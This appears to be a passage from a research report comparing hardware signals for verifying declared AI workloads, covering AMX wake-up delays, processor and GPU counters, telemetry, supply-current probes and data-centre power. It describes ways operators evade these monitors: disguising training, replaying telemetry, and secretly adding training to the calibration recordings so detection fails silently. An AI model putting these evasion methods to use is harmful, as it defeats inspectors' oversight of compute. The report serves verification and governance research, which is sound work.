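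That is speculation, and it has two obvious problems. A model waiting for requests also leaves the unit idle, sometimes at regular intervals. And a monitor that takes a reading every 20 milliseconds would usually miss a pause of two or three milliseconds. Nobody has tested whether the two patterns differ enough to tell apart.

### When the operator cooperates

Owners can check their own machines better with EXE.AMX_BUSY, the processor's counter of busy AMX cycles. Reading the counter doesn't wake the AMX unit, and the counter measures how much work the unit did. A wake-up delay can't measure that, because a probe could give the same reading after one multiplication as after a million. A provider billing customers for matrix work would therefore need the counter. Reading it normally requires special permission, which an owner can grant.

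Wake-up delays are more useful to someone who can't read the counter, such as a customer in a rented virtual machine. After a software update, for example, an engineer could quickly check whether a model still uses AMX or has fallen back on slower instructions by running the model and then a probe.

A customer who pays for a dedicated core could also check that nobody else is using it. The customer's programs would stay off the core's matrix unit (AMX) for 20 milliseconds and then probe it. If the probe is often fast, another program must be using the core. A slow probe would prove little, since another program may be running without using AMX. Nobody appears to have tried this, but the timing signal is well suited to it because the customer only needs to know whether the unit was in use.

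### When the operator does not cooperate

Every measure that closes the leak to attackers also blinds the monitor. The table shows what an overseer would see under the main defences.

| Defence | What the monitor's probes show | How it would look |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | Always about 50 cycles | Constant matrix work |
| Always cold | Always about 20,000 cycles | No matrix work |
| Reset at each context switch | Always about 20,000 cycles | No matrix work |
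| Multiplications added by the compiler | More fast results | More matrix work than the model needs |
| No shared cores | No readings from the model's core | Nothing to see |

An operator with something to hide could adopt any of these, but so could an honest operator who wants to protect customers. The overhead is modest, at most about 12% more power for keeping the unit warm. A well-secured server would also produce readings that never change, so such readings are poor evidence of cheating.

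Routine maintenance can have a similar effect. After the Lenovo or Red Hat update that removes the two deepest cold states, even the slowest probe takes only about 6,000 cycles. A monitor that treated anything under 10,000 cycles as a sign of activity would then report every core as constantly busy. The overseer would need to know when each update happened and recalibrate the monitor afterward.

An agreement could require operators to keep the factory power settings, but that would leave their customers exposed to a known security vulnerability. An inspector would also have to confirm the settings on a machine that the operator controls, and with that much access could probably read the performance counter instead.

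The results are also hard to trust because the operator controls the software that starts the probe, times it and reports the answer. Gargiulo and Kulp raise this problem for GPUs' self-reported activity data, which an operator could invent or replay from an earlier, permitted job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) make a similar point in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* about tests that send a chip problems to solve, since these run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

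An inspector could time the server's replies from outside with a trusted clock. But in the NetLoki experiment, Kalyanapu and colleagues needed 500 replies to recognise a wake-up delay with 99% confidence. With a 20-millisecond rest before each reply, the inspector would get about one result every 10 seconds, and the operator would still decide which core answered. Measuring a chip's electricity supply, as in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), does not rely on the operator's software.

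### The wrong chips for large training runs

Treaty proposals are mostly concerned with very large training runs, and these use GPUs, TPUs and similar accelerators. A rough calculation shows why Xeon processors are an unlikely substitute. Kalyanapu and colleagues give AMX a peak of 512 multiply-and-add operations per cycle in the bfloat16 format. Counting each of these as two operations, a 28-core processor at 2 GHz can perform

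$$2 \times 512 \times 28 \times (2 \times 10^9) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{13} \text{ operations per second}$$

An Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, has a peak of 31.2 × 10¹³ operations per second in the same format, about five times the Xeon's. Kimpson and colleagues cite a former US rule that required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that total would take 100,000 of these Xeons about 200 days, even at constant peak speed.

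A monitor on the Xeon could also miss the training of a very large model. Many GPU servers have a Xeon as their main processor, which prepares data and passes it to the GPUs. The GPUs do the matrix multiplication, so the Xeon's matrix unit may stay powered down.

Nobody has published evidence of a usable wake-up delay on the GPUs themselves. On their project page, Kalyanapu and colleagues say preliminary tests "confirm similar power-gating patterns" on the A100, but they give no measurements. Even if such a delay exists, it may be hard to monitor, because a program that stays loaded on a data-centre GPU can keep the chip out of its deepest idle state.

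### What the monitor would learn about customers

A monitor would also collect information that customers may want to keep private. Readings taken throughout the day would show when a company's model is busy, and therefore roughly when the company's own customers are using it. If the monitor's owner could also send inputs to the model, they could carry out the attacks on early exits and training data.

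An auditor looking for signs that a company trained on data it had no right to use could, with the company's permission, check the model's confidence scores, which are far more informative than a probe of wake-up delays. Some auditors might welcome such a probe, but using it without permission would be carrying out the attack.

An overseer could limit what a monitor reveals by keeping only a summary. A monitor taking 50 readings a second collects up to 116 bits per second from each core. If it reported only the percentage of fast readings in each hour, rounded to a whole number, it would pass on fewer than 7 bits an hour. That would still show how active a core was, but would hide how the model handled any single input.

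A summary protects customers only while the monitor is secure. The provider has to run the monitor on every customer's core to take readings, even if it otherwise keeps customers apart. An attacker who took control of the monitor would no longer have to get a program onto the right core, which is probably the hardest part of the attack.

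## How do wake-up delays compare with other signals for checking AI workloads?

An overseer who can't trust the operator's software can measure the electricity a chip uses. Tom Kimpson tested this on a data-centre GPU in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). The operator declares what the GPU will run, and a sensor outside the machine helps check that the GPU runs nothing else.

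### The current in a GPU's power cable

The sensor is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. A changing current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, which creates a voltage in the coil:

$$v = M \, \frac{dI}{dt}$$

Here I is the current, and M is a constant that depends on how the coil is built. The probe's electronics add up this voltage over time to recover the current. A steady current creates no voltage, so the readings show fluctuations in the GPU's current but not its total power use.

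Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current measurements from one Nvidia H200 GPU, taken about 200,000 times a second. The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and the prohibited activity was training. In some runs, Kimpson disguised the training, using five methods that included mixing it with permitted work and changing its timing.

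An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of both permitted and prohibited work, so it may miss a disguise that its examples didn't include. One-class detection learns only from permitted work and flags anything that looks too different. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each example stands alone. Unusual examples tend to need fewer splits. The standard score is

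$$s = 2^{-\bar{h}/c}$$

where h̄ is the average number of splits it takes to isolate an example, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. A higher score means a more unusual example.

The model scored the current in five-second windows. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 95% of windows in a separate recording of permitted work stayed below. The model therefore flags a window if isolating it takes less than about two-thirds of the expected number of splits.

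The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including the disguised ones. Kimpson then ran it continuously on a day of new recordings, with an alarm whenever it flagged three of five successive windows. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, though for 47 of them an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the other 141, the median delay before the alarm was 3.0 seconds. This is close to the shortest delay the three-of-five rule allows, because the windows started one second apart.

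The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 28.5 minutes, without a false alarm. If false alarms come at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time E is e^(−λE). Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for the rate:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{0.475 \text{ hours}} \approx 6.3 \text{ per hour}$$

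A busy GPU could therefore cause several false alarms an hour without contradicting the test. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would add up to about 1,100 an hour in a data centre with a separate monitor on each of 10,000 GPUs.

An alarm also shows only that the GPU ran something undeclared. When it ran ordinary non-AI programs that weren't on the list of permitted work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

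### Loud and silent failures

The method needs reference recordings of permitted work on the operator's own hardware. Some train the model and others set the threshold. If inspectors leave a permitted activity out of both sets, the monitor raises obvious false alarms. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Inspectors would notice this at once and could make a new recording.

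If the operator secretly runs training during the recordings used to set up the monitor, the monitor can fail silently. Either the model learns to treat training as normal, or the threshold rises above training's scores. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. The monitor then missed the best-hidden training run completely and raised no extra alarms on permitted work.

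Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves, but in this case they would have wrongly concluded that it worked, because it still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. A useful test would have to resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training does.

An honest mistake can be just as damaging. When Kimpson trained the model only on text generation but included idle time in the threshold recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. References may also need to cover several days. In a rough check against a reference taken from about four minutes of one run, 29% of the same kind of work on other days was flagged, compared with 11% of the rest of that run.

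Kimpson gives other limits. The study covers one GPU and one small model, whereas large training runs use many GPUs at once. An operator with many models would have to declare and record every kind of work those models do. Kimpson didn't adapt the disguises to the detector and left out the disguise that had worked best in earlier studies. The 99.9% figure comes from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method, although the monitor's results come from new recordings.

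### Recognising training by its power use

Gargiulo and Kulp used the same kind of probe on an H200, but trained an ordinary classifier on labelled examples. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The weight update, when the GPU's power dips briefly, is the easiest part of training to recognise.

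They also disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule based on the power dip raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

But the accuracy may not carry over to other workloads. Kimpson built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's data and tested them on the newer recordings. One missed the best-hidden training run, and the other misclassified all the permitted prompt reading as training.

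A single power meter might be able to monitor a whole data centre for AI training. In a large training run, the GPUs compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that two readings a second could be enough to detect this rhythm. At a 1% false alarm rate, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data.

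The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%. But all the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

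Power is a poor guide to how much computation a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues write a chip's power as

$$P = r F + P_0$$

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ covers everything else. The operator can change r through the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. A lot of cheap work can therefore use as much power as a little expensive work. On Nvidia A100s, they calculated that a power reading alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the GPU's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under strict conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

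### Signals from inside the machine

In *How to verify Intel AMX usage with processor counters*, an Intel employee who posts as Thomas_W_Intel demonstrates the performance counter for busy AMX cycles. On an idle server, the counter read zero on every core. While a language model ran, it showed 77 to 84 million busy cycles in one second on many cores, about 5% of the 1.6 billion clock ticks in that second, and about 83,000 on others.

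Kalyanapu and colleagues call this the only AMX counter, but a list of processor events hosted by DragonFly BSD includes separate counters for completed 8-bit integer and bfloat16 operations. Inference often uses 8-bit integers and training seldom does, so comparing the two counts might help distinguish them, though nobody appears to have tested this.

GPUs also have performance counters, which Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used in *Wave* to check which model a GPU was running. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, lists tests on Nvidia's RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put Wave's accuracy at 87% to 93% and report that reading its 24 counters made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, because Wave relies on a debugging tool that isn't meant to run all the time. *ShadowScope* (2025) uses performance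 counters and other signals to compare GPU programs with trusted recordings, but it looks for tampering, not undeclared AI work.

Rahman and Tajdari avoided the slowdown by using telemetry, the routine readings that a GPU reports to its management software. They took nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Over about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. When an opponent who knew how an earlier version worked disguised training in new ways, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of it.

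Energy use helps the classifier because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. An operator can spread that energy over a longer period but can't avoid using it without training less.

These results hold only if nobody tampers with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need hardware to protect the readings, sign them and check the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues say the necessary protections don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that training and inference may come to look more alike, which would make any classifier of this kind less useful.

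### How the signals compare

An inspector can also time a task. One test by Monfared and colleagues stores 60 gigabytes of data in an H100's memory and times a calculation on it. The calculation takes over 350 milliseconds longer if the data is in the server's main memory instead, so a delay may show that a large model is taking up the H100's memory. The inspector can also check the answer, which makes the result harder to fake.

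| Signal | What it shows | Access needed | Detail | Disturbs the work? | Depends on the operator's honesty? | Tested on AI accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-up delay | How recently a core multiplied matrices | A program on the same core | Five levels, about 50 readings a second | Slightly | Yes, if the operator runs the probe | AMX only, as an attack |
| AMX counters | Busy cycles and completed operations | Special permission on the server | A count for each core | Very little | Yes | AMX, but not for classifying work |
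| GPU performance counters | Activity inside the GPU | A profiling tool on the server | 24 counters in Wave | Severely in Wave | Yes | Three types of GPU |
| GPU telemetry, including on-chip power | Power, temperature, memory use and activity | Management software | Nine readings, once a second | No measurable effect | Yes | Nine types of GPU |
| Supply current | Fluctuations in one GPU's current | A probe on the power cable | 200,000 or more readings a second | No | Only for the reference, if the method uses one | One H200 in each study |
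| Data-centre power | The rhythm of a large training run | A meter on the site's supply | Two or more readings a second | No | No | Simulation only |
| Timed tasks | Competition for the GPU's circuits or memory | Permission to run tasks on the GPU | Varies by task | Yes, by using computing time or memory | Partly, but the inspector can check the answers | T4 and H100, without error rates |

### Do wake-up delays add anything?

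Wake-up delays add almost nothing to the other signals for recognising AI work. On a Xeon, performance counters measure the hardware unit that wakes up more precisely than the delay does. On GPUs, telemetry and supply current have recognised AI work in tests, but nobody has shown that a wake-up delay can.

A more plausible use of wake-up delays is to cross-check the AMX counters. If an operator reports zero busy cycles on a core but probes there are often fast, something must be using the unit, so the report is false. The monitor's own probes would add little to the count, since 50 multiplications a second would keep the unit busy for a few thousand cycles at most. Slow probes on a core with a high reported count would be weaker evidence of a false report. If the server resets the unit at every context switch, probes are always slow, even when an accurate counter shows heavy use.

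This cross-check works only against someone who can falsify the counter but not the probe. An operator who controls the server's software can usually falsify both. The inspector can't verify a probe's result the way they can verify the answer to a timed task. A customer who runs the probe in a rented virtual machine has a better chance of catching a false report, although the provider's software may be able to alter the clock the probe reads.

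Measurements from outside the machine would be a stronger cross-check. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall. Inspectors could do something similar in a data centre with their own current probe. If an operator replayed telemetry from an earlier job, the rises and falls in that telemetry would probably not match the current in the cable. The probe would also work on the GPUs that large training runs use, so it seems a better investment than a monitor based on wake-up delays.
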